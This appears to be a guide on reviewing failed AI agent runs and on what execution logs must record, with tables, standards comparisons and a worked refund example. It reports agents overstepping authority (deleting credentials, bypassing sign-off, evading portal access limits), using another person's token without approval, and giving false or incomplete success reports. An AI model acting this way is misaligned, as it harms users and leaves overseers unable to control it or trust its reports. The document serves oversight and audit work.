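# Reviewing failed runs of AI agents: what logs must show for a person to judge what went wrong

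## What a failed run is and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by choosing and calling tools. It may search a database, edit files, send email or issue payments, often with nobody watching. When an attempt fails, the agent's owner, the person responsible for the agent and its permissions, must work out what happened from records. How much the owner can learn from them depends on how the attempt failed and who wrote each record.

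### How a run proceeds

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from trigger to stop. The trigger may be a customer's message, a set time of day or a call from another program. The agent's model produces only text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines the harness as the code that runs the agent's tool calls.

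The harness builds the model's input from its instructions, the task, a list of the available tools and whatever has happened in the run so far. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the file to read or the table to query. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. Each pass through this loop is a step. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a paper on databases for agent records, describes the same loop and calls the whole sequence a "trajectory".

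Reviewers who confuse tool calls with requests will miscount attempts. A tool call is the model's decision to use a tool, while a request is a message sent to a service. If the service does not answer and the tool's code tries twice more, one tool call has caused three requests, and the model may receive only the last result.

A request to a protected service carries a credential (a key, token or account) that proves its right to act. The authority behind the credential often belongs to someone else, as when an agent works through an employee's account. Passing on authority in this way is called delegation. The service checks the credential against its access rules and may refuse the request. Unlike a request that broke or timed out, a refused request will normally fail again with the same credential until somebody changes the rule.

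A run ends when the model sends its final message, when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, when an error halts it, or when a person intervenes. The stop reason is the condition that the harness records as having ended the run.

### Three kinds of failure

A run may stop before it finishes the task (early stop). It may end normally and report success although the result is wrong or incomplete (false success). Or it may finish the task but exceed its authority in doing so (overreach).

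Whether a broken tool leads to an early stop or a false success depends a good deal on how the tool breaks. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents through 2,100 runs with planned faults such as a locked database, a forbidden file or a truncated result. The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of runs, reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong answer as fact in 17.3%. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents honestly admitted the failure in 78.1% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, they confidently gave a wrong answer in 38.3%. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the correct figure was 48,750 dollars. Nothing in that run looks like an error, because the read succeeded and the total was correct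 for the rows the agent received.

These percentages come from runs with deliberately broken tools, so they don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The share of wrong answers asserted as fact also varied by model, from 5.5% for the best of the four agents to 25.9% for the worst.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) introduces the term "false success" for any mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed a task and the actual state of the system. In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund that does not exist in the database. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs from a benchmark of simulated customer service. False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Advani takes the telecom figure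 as a hint that independent checking suppresses false successes, but notes that showing cause would require testing more settings where the customer can check.

The error in a failed run can come from outside the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* describes services that return a success status code and a well-formed answer containing a wrong number. A run can also pass its tests and still have failed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 agent runs on security-focused programming tasks, typically code that passes its unit tests but is insecure.

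Overreach is even harder to see in the result, because the result may be exactly what the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup. The benchmark's success check looks for whether the rubbish was removed, so a run that also destroys the credentials still passes. The paper classes this as a problem of authorization, not capability, which seems right because a more capable agent with the same idea of its permissions would delete the same file.

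An agent can also overreach without changing anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as telephoning an airport when the task did not call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Reading leaves no change for a later inspection to find, so only a record of the access will reveal it. In customer service, an agent may overreach by doing the customer a favour. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline runs by GPT-5 that had earned full marks on a benchmark but that an automatic judge had flagged for breaches of procedure. Closer analysis confirmed breaches in 30 of them, including offers of compensation that the airline's policy did not allow.

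A run can fail in more than one of these ways. The reviewer has to check whether the agent was authorized to act as it did, even when the outcome is right, and check for side effects even when the run stopped early.

### How failed runs reach a reviewer

An early stop usually shows in the run's own records, because the harness logs an error or an exhausted limit, or the agent says in its last message that it could not finish. Somebody outside the run has to notice false success and overreach, mainly through a person's complaint, an alert from the affected service, or a random sample of runs.

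User complaints are a poor way to find the most serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure in Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users to rate them. The kinds that participants judged more serious tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 participants rated each kind, and some had never experienced it, so this is evidence more of what users expect than of what they actually notice. The study also gives a reason not to estimate failure rates from complaints, since how often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

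People harmed by a failed run may also not know that an agent was involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent, so their complaints would have described an outage, and someone would have had to trace it back to a run.

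The affected service can raise an alert before the agent's operator knows anything is wrong. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20. Without an alert, the delay can be far longer. According to the same article, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on June 18 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice on September 10, twelve weeks later.

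Random sampling can find failures that prompted no complaint or alert, but the sample must be large enough. If a proportion *p* of runs fail in a particular way, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure affects 2% of runs, a reviewer who recognises it on sight has a 64% chance of finding it in a sample of 50 runs and about a 95% chance in a sample of 150.

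Ordinary code should make the random draw, not an agent. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. Three selected almost nothing. GPT-6 Sol came near the target rate but chose by the request's identifier. In one batch of 1,008, it picked 17 requests, all among the 18 with the numerically lowest identifiers. Anyone who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could have kept a request out of review. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models almost always followed it.

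Reviewers with little time will want to look first at runs that seem suspicious. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) selects runs using indicators that take little compute, such as failed calls, loops and stalled conversations, without using another model. Human annotators found 82% of the runs selected this way informative, compared with 54% of runs drawn at random. Using a second language model to select runs looks less promising. In Advani's customer-service data, no such judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated confident closing language as proof of completion. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

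When runs are chosen for review because they look suspicious, the findings no longer describe the agent's work as a whole. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own human review, where automatic flags guided the choice of runs. It also reports that the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 runs, confirmed them all in one step. An owner who wants both to find failures and to know how common they are should keep a suspicious set and a random set, estimate the failure rate only from the random set, and hide the flags from whoever reads either.

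### The records and who writes them

A run can leave four records: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it executed, its closing report, and a record that the service it called may keep. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness logs the calls as they occur. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plan, log and report across 5,851 programming sessions.

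| Record | Who writes it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before or during the work | What the agent announced | Whether any of it happened |
| Execution log | The harness, step by step | Which tools the model called, in what order, and what came back | Whether the returned data were true, and what the service did with the request |
| Self-report | The agent, at the end | What the agent told the user | Whether that account is correct or complete |
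| Service-side record | The system that the agent called | Which requests arrived, under which credential, and what they changed | Why the agent sent them |

The plan is a weak standard for judging a run. The agents in these sessions abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards when a session had strayed far from its plan. The researchers could recover a plan from fewer than half of the sessions. A reviewer can use a departure from the plan only as a guide to where to look. The agent's self-report covers less than many users suppose, since it referred on average to about one in eleven executed actions.

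So a review relies mainly on the execution log. *Agent observability*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes how to rebuild a run from this log as a tree, with the agent's run at the top and the model calls and tool calls beneath it. But the harness records only its own side of each exchange, so a reviewer who needs to know whether a refund exists, for example, has to check the payment system. The service's record is especially useful because a different system wrote it, but it won't help if the service gave a wrong answer and logged a success.

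Software products instead divide their logs by purpose. Celigo, which sells integration software, distinguishes three types in its product documentation. Execution logs record what happened while an agent ran. Audit logs record who created, edited or deployed the agent and its tools. Error records help people repair and retry requests that failed or broke off. After a failed run, Celigo advises checking the execution log first to find the tool or rule that caused the failure, then the audit log for the hours around the failure, in case somebody had just changed the configuration.

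"Audit log" often has a wider meaning than Celigo gives it. In the wider sense, it is a protected record that others can check, showing who did what and under which authory, and it covers the agent's actions as well as the administrators'. An owner should find out which meaning a supplier intends before relying on the term. Error records can miss false successes and overreaches, because these may not involve a failed request. An owner who reviews only the error queue will therefore see little besides early stops.

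### What the owner must be able to answer

A review has to answer five questions, and no single record answers them all.

- Why did the run stop? The stop reason in the execution log is the place to begin, though a run that ended normally may still have failed.
- Which tool did each action use, and which credential? The log should name both, and the service-side record can confirm the credential.
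- How many attempts did the agent make? The answer needs separate counts of tool calls and of requests.
- Where did it go wrong? The decisive step is the earliest one after which nobody could still expect the run to succeed. It may come long before the step at which the run stopped, as with the half-read revenue table.
- What should change? The remedy may be a narrower permission, a wider one, a repaired tool or a clearer instruction, and the owner cannot choose among them without the other four answers.

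The article in Infosecurity Magazine proposes a similar set of questions, with more weight on who approved the agent and what it had read before it acted. It also suggests that owners run a test before anything has failed, by choosing one consequential action that a live agent took in the past week and trying to answer the questions from existing records alone.

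## What the log must record

An owner can answer the five questions of a review only if the harness recorded the necessary information during the run. The exact text the model received exists for a few seconds, and nobody can reliably rebuild it later. A token's permissions may also have changed by the time of the review. The harness writes some fields only once because they describe the whole run, but it has to write the others at every step.

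### Fields for the whole run

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which records belong to this run? |
| Task, in the words the agent received | What should the agent have done? |
| Trigger and start time | Who or what started the run, and when? |
| Owner | Who answers for the agent and its permissions? |
| Agent version, model and model settings | Which software made the decisions? |
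| Prompt version | Which standing instructions did the agent have? |
| Tools offered, with their descriptions | What else could the agent have tried? |
| Permissions in force, for each credential within reach | What could each credential do at that moment? |
| Stop reason and end time | What ended the run? |
| Closing report | What did the agent tell the user? |

The log may need to record both the model name the agent requested and the version that produced the response. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, the database company Greptime's guide to a set of logging conventions, gives the example of a program that requests "gpt-4o" and gets its response from a particular dated version of that model. If the provider changes which version the general name refers to, an agent may behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing.

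A log can identify the prompt by version number alone only if the owner keeps the text of every version and nobody edits an old one in place. If the log also records a hash of the text (a short code computed from it, which changes if the text does), a reviewer can confirm that the stored version is the one the agent used.

The list of available tools matters most when an agent failed to do something. If it never looked up an item's price, the reviewer needs to know whether it had a tool for that. The log should also include each tool's description, because the model chooses among tools largely based on their descriptions.

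The log should record the permissions the agent had during the run. Owners are likely to skip them because the access rules are already on file, but the file shows today's rules. A reviewer who reads it three weeks after the run may judge the agent by a limit that didn't exist at the time. The harness can copy the rules into the log or store a reference to a dated version of them. The entry should cover every credential the agent could reach, including any the owner never meant it to use. In the Kiro outage, the harm came through access that the agent had inherited from an engineer.

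### Fields for each step

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Step number and identifier | Where does this step come in the run? |
| Full model input | What information did the model have when it decided? |
| Full model output | What did the model decide, and what reason did it give? |
| Tool and arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Credential identifier | Under whose authority did it try? |
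| Requests sent, each with an identifier, a time and an outcome | How many attempts did one tool call cause? |
| Result returned to the model | What came back? |
| Error type | Did the service refuse the request, or did the request break or time out? |
| Start and end times | How long did the step take, and what else was happening then? |
| Approval, where the step needed one | Who agreed to it? |

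The full input is the text that the harness sent to the model at that step. It may differ from the record of earlier steps, because many harnesses shorten or summarise a long history to fit the model's limit. A price that a tool returned at step 3, for example, may be missing from the input by step 20. If the model then uses a wrong price, a reviewer who has only a log of outputs can't tell whether the model failed to use the right price or no longer had it.

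Results can also change on the way to the model. For example, a tool may receive a thousand rows and pass on only the first hundred. When the harness or the tool cuts a result, the log should mark the cut and give the original length. With that mark, a reviewer could have seen in the log what caused an error like the half-read revenue table.

The log should record refusals and timeouts as different error types. A service that refuses a request has normally done nothing, but after a timeout nobody on the agent's side knows whether the service acted, so the log should give the outcome as "unknown". If the log records only "failed", the reader may assume that nothing happened.

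Shared identifiers connect the harness's log to the records of the services it calls. Greptime describes a common problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use tools that run on separate servers. The agent's side and the server's side produce separate traces, with nothing to link them. If the agent's side sends its trace identifier with the request and the server records it, the server's entries appear under the tool call that caused them. Without a shared identifier, a reviewer has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several runs call the same service in the same second.

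### A failed refund as a log

In this constructed example, a customer asks a shop to refund a lamp that arrived damaged. The lamp cost €48 and the whole order €84, so the correct refund is €48. The harness limits each run to four minutes, then stops all tool use and prompts the model for one closing message.

| Run field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | R-204 |
| Trigger | Customer's message, 10:00:00 |
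| Task | Refund the damaged lamp in order 5519 |
| Owner | Manager of customer service |
| Model and prompt | Model M, prompt version 12 |
| Tools offered | read_order, refund |
| Agent's own token (A) | May read orders and refund up to €50 |
| Support lead's token (L) | May refund up to €500; no approval on record for this run |
| Stop reason | Time limit, 10:04:00 |
| Closing report | "The payment service was down. I made no refund." |

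| Step | Time | Model's decision | Token | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:04 | read_order, order 5519 | A | 1 | Lamp €48, lampshade €36, total €84 |
| 2 | 10:00:12 | "Refund the order total." refund, €84 | A | 1 | Refused: above the token's €50 limit |
| 3 | 10:00:21 | refund, €84 | A | 1 | Refused: above the token's €50 limit |
| 4 | 10:00:40 to 10:02:10 | refund, €84 | L | 3 | All timed out; outcome unknown |
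| 5 | 10:02:28 to 10:03:58 | refund, €84 | L | 3 | All timed out; outcome unknown |
| 6 | 10:04:00 | Closing report | none | 0 | Run ends |

The real log would also hold the full input and output of each step, and a line for each request. The refund tool uses a client library, ready-made code that handles the connection to the payment service. When a request times out after 30 seconds, the library sends it again, up to three times in all. It doesn't resend a request the service has refused. The run therefore contains five tool calls and nine requests, and the model had information only about the five calls.

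Step 1 shows why the log must include tool results. The tool returned both the price of the lamp and the order total, so the agent had the right figure before it chose the wrong one in step 2. If the tool had returned only the total, the log would look the same from step 2 onwards, but the owner would have to fix the tool.

### What existing schemes cover

An owner can base these fields on existing schemes. Security standards have long prescribed what audit records must contain, and software suppliers have begun to agree on names for what agents do. But these schemes serve different purposes, and each leaves out something a review needs.

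The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Its control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, subjects or objects involved. An optional enhancement lets an organisation require further details, such as the access rule the system applied. Another limits personal information in audit records to the elements identified in a privacy risk assessment.

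AU-3 covers authority and outcome well. For step 4 of the refund run, it would require a record that the harness sent a refund request to the payment service at 10:00:40 with the support lead's token, and that the request timed out. It doesn't require a record of what the model had read before it decided, or of which model and instructions were in use, and it doesn't clearly require the amount. A log could therefore satisfy AU-3 without any sign that the agent had confused a total with a price. The identity item also creates a risk, since a record that names only the token's holder makes the support lead look like the person who acted. The section on tools and credentials covers how to record delegation.

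OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for the records software emits about what it is doing, and its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in those records. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. Spans can contain other spans, and in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* they form the same kind of tree that the AAIF guide describes.

For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and a call identifier, and requires an error type if the operation ended in an error. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone turns them on. The convention defines the result field for successful calls, so the explanation for a refusal, such as "above the token's €50 limit", has no obvious place in it. The explanation may still appear in the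 next step's input, if the owner records that. For the run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation's identifier and the model. The standing instructions and the list of tools are also opt-in, and the page advises against recording the tool list by default because it can be large.

With the default settings, the log of the refund run would contain one order read and four refund calls, with their durations and error types but no amounts. A reviewer could see that the refund tool failed in two different ways, but not that the agent had asked for €84 or that the lamp cost €48.

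OpenTelemetry's "finish reasons" record why the model stopped producing text, for example because it had finished its message or was calling a tool. They are easy to misread as the reason the run ended. In the refund run, every finish reason could look normal even though the time limit stopped the work.

Even with everything switched on, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no attribute for the credential, the permissions in force or the attempt number, all of which a review needs. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for ordinary web requests, and web request spans beneath the tool call would show the retries if the client library emits them. An owner has to add the credential and the permissions as custom fields.

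Sources disagree on whether the conventions became stable in 2026, meaning that the names would no longer change without notice. OpenTelemetry's own pages on model calls and on agents carry the label "Development", and the one on agents treats a stable version as yet to come. Greptime found the same label in May 2026 and no public timetable for removing it. OpenTelemetry's pages don't support two reports that the conventions are stable. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026), a vendor's article from March, says the conventions for spans that record model calls became stable early in the year. Business Tech Navigator reports the release of a stable specification from a new, separate repository.

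The conventions did move to a separate repository, which may have added to the confusion. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice, directs readers there and announces no change of status. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, the move came with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions, and the new repository is also labeled "Development". The names may therefore change again, so an owner should store the version of the conventions with each log. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search that uses only the new name will miss older runs.

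Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, shows what a deployed agent records. Microsoft lists nine types of event:

- a chat response to the user
- a call to the model
- a tool call
- the start or end of an agent's session
- a decision about which agent should act
- a handoff from one agent to another
- a command that the agent ran on Azure's command line
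- a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action
- a snapshot of an incident, with its severity, status and outcome

Every event has a timestamp and shared identifiers, including those for the trace, the conversation and the parent operation. For each tool call, the product writes one entry with the arguments when the call starts and another with the result when it ends. Both entries have the same call identifier. If a run stops in the middle of a call, the start entry remains and shows what the agent was attempting.

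Unlike OpenTelemetry's defaults, this log would include the €84, but it would show less about the reasons for it. The fields Microsoft lists for a model call include the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in the input and output, but not the text itself. They also don't name a credential. Azure records changes to the agent's managed identity, the account it uses there, in a separate activity log, so a reviewer who suspects that permissions changed recently has to search that log too.

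| Field | AU-3 | OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Azure SRE Agent, fields listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and trigger | Source of the event | Messages, opt-in | Conversation; incident number and title |
| Owner | Identity of people involved | None | None |
| Model | None | Model requested and model that answered | Model |
| Standing instructions | None | Prompt name; text opt-in | None |
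| Tools offered | None | Opt-in | None |
| Permissions in force | Optional addition | None | Level of autonomy, for incidents |
| Full model input | None | Opt-in | Token count only |
| Tool arguments and result | Outcome only | Opt-in | Yes |
| Credential | Identity of the subject | None | None |
| Error type | Outcome | Required after an error | Tool output; a separate event for model errors |
| Times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
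| Identifiers that link steps | None | Yes | Yes |
| Number of requests per tool call | None | None | None |

Together, the schemes would fill most of the rows, but none has a field for the number of requests per tool call. That number has to come from the tool's own code or the library it uses. An owner who starts from OpenTelemetry should switch on the opt-in fields and add AU-3's identity item.

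### How much the inputs and metadata matter

Full inputs are the largest part of a log and often the most private, so an owner needs to know how much they help a reviewer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing parts of the record and measuring how often an automatic reviewer could still find the cause of a failure.

The researchers collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed, and named the resulting benchmark TraceElephant. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, a fixed team under a central coordinator, produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44. The tasks came from public benchmarks of research questions, web searches and programming. The researchers recorded the runs with a small program that sat between the agents and the model and copied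 every request and response, so they didn't have to alter the agents. An owner who can't modify a supplier's harness could use the same method if the harness lets them change the address it uses to reach its model.

Each record had two parts. The metadata described the run as a whole: the task, the agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. The step records gave each step's input and output and, where the agent used a tool, the tool's name, arguments, result and status.

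Three people with at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems read the complete records. For each failure, they named the component responsible (an agent, or a part of one such as its planner) and the decisive step, meaning the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they chose the later step.

Before discussing any cases, the annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Although they were experienced and had all the material available, they often disagreed about the step. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion, and the researchers used the agreed answers as the standard.

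Language models then tried to find the same answers. In one method, the model received the whole record in a single prompt. In another, an agent could look through all the outputs and open the input of any step. The scores are the share of failures in which the method named the right component or the exact step.

| What the reviewer could read | Single prompt: component | Single prompt: step | Agent: component | Agent: step |
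|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Without inputs and metadata, the agent's accuracy on the decisive step fell from 0.30 to 0.17, a 43% drop, or roughly 29 fewer correct answers in 220. Chen and colleagues give the difference as 76%, which is the gain from 0.17 to 0.30, although the paper calls it a drop in one place. Removing only the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing only the metadata. Accuracy on the component fell less, from 0.66 to 0.54, presumably because a component's role is often clear from its outputs.

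An older benchmark, Who&When, contains only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, about 39 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from those logs. This is more direct evidence about human reviewers, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of which cases were unclear. They didn't have separate groups review the same runs with and without inputs.

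The automatic reviewer's accuracy also depended on what it had besides the record. An agent that only read the record identified the decisive step 30.3% of the time, and one that could also rerun part of the task with a corrected input did so 33.3% of the time. Without the right answer to the task, or a test result in its place, these figures fell to 26.1% and 27.6%. Splitting up the record lowered accuracy from 28.1% with a single prompt to 16.7% when a model received the steps one at a time, and to 12.9% when it repeatedly halved the record.

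Most of these results come from GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The gap between the rows is more useful because the reviewer was the same in each. A stronger model might guess more of the missing inputs or make better use of them when it has them, and the study doesn't show which. Because it removed the metadata as one block, it also doesn't show whether the prompts, the tool list or the system's code helped most. The records' listed fields include no credentials or times, so the case for logging those rests on the questions they answer, not on this experiment.

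The study suggests that owners who save space by keeping only the last few steps before a failure would discard the most valuable part of the log. In Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the decisive steps were concentrated early in the run, often in the first plan. Early errors were also the hardest to find in Magentic-One, where the automatic reviewer identified 8% of errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. The log must also cover more than one kind of component. Components that dealt with websites, files or code caused about half of the failures or more, but planners and coordinators caused between 18% and 29%.

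### What to leave out

OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Its page on model calls gives three reasons to keep this content out of ordinary logs: it takes up a lot of storage, regulations may restrict it, and people who are allowed to see technical records are often not allowed to see customers' data. The default suits a team that wants to know why its agent is slow, but if the agent can move money or delete files, the log will lack much of the evidence a reviewer needs.

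A log should never contain the credential itself, because anyone who read the log could then use it. More people can usually read a log than have access to the credential. An identifier such as "token L" is enough to show a reviewer which credential the agent used. Removing the credential from the request isn't sufficient, because tool results can also contain secrets. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, the harness will copy the password into the input of every later step.

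So the filter has to run on everything before the harness writes the entry. If it runs later, secrets sit in the log until then and may be copied into backups. Filters that look for known patterns catch keys and card numbers fairly well but can miss a password in the middle of a sentence. Chen and colleagues filtered their records automatically and then inspected each one by hand before publication. That was feasible for a research benchmark built on public tasks, but an owner with thousands of runs a day can't inspect each one. Filtered content may therefore still contain secrets, which is a reason to restrict who can read it.

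The log should replace each removed value with a label that gives its type, such as "card number removed". Otherwise, a reviewer could think the model never received the value. Sometimes the reviewer also needs to know whether two removed values were the same, for instance to check whether the agent refunded the card that the customer had paid with. If the log includes a keyed hash of each value, which is a code computed from the value and a secret key, the reviewer can compare the hashes instead. An ordinary hash protects short values such as phone numbers poorly, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

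The log can also omit personal details that are irrelevant to the task. In the refund run, neither the payment service nor the reviewer needs the delivery address, but the log must keep the order number, the items, the prices and the amount requested. Better still, the order tool can return only what the agent needs, which also keeps the address out of the model's input. If the address is removed only from the log, the log no longer matches what the model received, so the mark matters here too.

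Most of the storage goes to repeated text, since each step's input contains the steps before it. If the instructions and tools take up *b* tokens and every step adds *k* more, the inputs over *n* steps total *nb* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. When *b* is 3,000, *k* is 1,000 and *n* is 30, that is 525,000 tokens, of which only about 33,000 are distinct text. In Microsoft's example entry for a model call, the input is 29,828 tokens and the output is 871.

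The harness can avoid most of this by storing each message once and listing, for every step, which messages the input contained and in what order. In the example above, this cuts the volume to about a sixteenth, plus the lists, and loses nothing. This works only if each list matches what the harness actually sent. When the harness summarises old messages, the summary is new text and needs its own entry.

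OpenTelemetry gives owners three options for the content: leave it out, store it in the spans with everything else, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. It considers storing content in the spans suitable where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any applicable privacy rules, as in testing before release. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, because a separate store can have its own access rules. Greptime reports that most teams end up using a separate store in production, but it gives no count and sells a database that could serve as that store.

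The separate store suits the review of failed runs because engineers can see the order of steps, the error types and the times without reading a customer's messages, while a reviewer with a reason can open the content of a particular run. OpenTelemetry also allows for an upload routine that runs even when the tracing system drops the span to save space. The owner then has to keep the reference somewhere else, or the reviewer won't be able to match the content to a run.

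A cheaper compromise is to hold the content until the run ends and keep it only if the run failed. This works for early stops but would discard the content of most false successes and overreaches. An owner who chooses it should hold the content of every run for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and keep a random sample for longer.

How much the log keeps should depend on what the agent can do. If the agent only drafts text for a person to check, the step records and a random sample of full content may be enough. If it can make payments, delete data, send messages or read private data, the owner should keep the full inputs and outputs of every run in a restricted store, with secrets filtered out. The refund agent belongs in the second group even though its own token had a €50 limit, because it could reach another token with a €500 limit.

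## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and available

The refund agent used the support lead's token with no approval on record. If its tools could also have changed the log, a reviewer could not rely on any entry in it. An agent may delete its own log without trying to hide anything. For example, one assigned to free disk space may delete the log along with other old files. Crashes, routine deletion and people who could be harmed by what the log shows can damage it too.

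### Where to record a run

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposal for a common record format, points out that an agent in charge of its own log could leave entries out or invent them. The model can act only through tools, so the owner has to check what those tools can access. A tool that runs commands on the harness's machine under the same user account can usually edit any file the harness can, including the log.

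An owner can record a run in the harness, at a tool gateway (a program that all tool traffic must pass through) or in the called service, and can send copies of the record to a separate audit store.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's full input and output, tool calls and results | Requests that a tool's own code sends; entries not yet saved when the harness crashes |
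| Tool gateway | Each call or request that passes, and whether the gateway allowed it | The model's input and reasons; traffic that takes another route |
| Called service | Requests that arrived, the credential and the resulting change | Requests lost on the way; the agent's reasons; often, who used a shared credential |
| Separate audit store | Whatever the other components send | Whatever they don't send; mistakes in what they do send |

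The harness has to write the main log, because no other component handles both the model's text and the tool calls. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), an engineering blog post, also has the harness write the log. It adds that the harness should send entries to a separate store using a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them, and that reviewers should read the store with a different credential. The agent's tools should not be able to reach either credential. For the refund agent, the owner would have to check this directly, since the agent's token list was already found to be longer than it needed.

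A gateway's position affects what it can count. A gateway between the harness and the tools would have recorded the refund run's five tool calls, and one between the tools and the services all nine requests. Only the payment service can show whether any of the six requests that timed out moved money.

These arrangements protect the log from the agent but not from the people who run it. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, argues for independent custody because operators can change any log they control. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes keeping two copies and comparing them every hour or every day. The agent's operators control a searchable copy, and a compliance team or outside auditor controls a copy that accepts only new entries. For an internal review, a second team is probably a good enough custodian. If a customer or regulator may dispute the result, an outside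 custodian is worth the cost and the extra exposure of private data.

For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a log entry before and after any action that moves money or changes an outside system. The harness should send the request only after the log store confirms the first entry. Otherwise a crash could lose the entry while the payment goes through. An agent that makes payments should stop if the log store is unreachable.

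### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash chain makes later changes visible. The harness computes a hash for each entry from the new record and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is the hash function. A toy function is enough to show how the chain works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount in euros that the agent tried to refund, and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 25, the six steps of the refund run give this chain:

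| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 × 25 + 0 = 175 | 175 |
| 2 | 84 | 7 × 175 + 84 = 1,309 | 309 |
| 3 | 84 | 7 × 309 + 84 = 2,247 | 247 |
| 4 | 84 | 7 × 247 + 84 = 1,813 | 813 |
| 5 | 84 | 7 × 813 + 84 = 5,775 | 775 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 × 775 + 0 = 5,425 | 425 |

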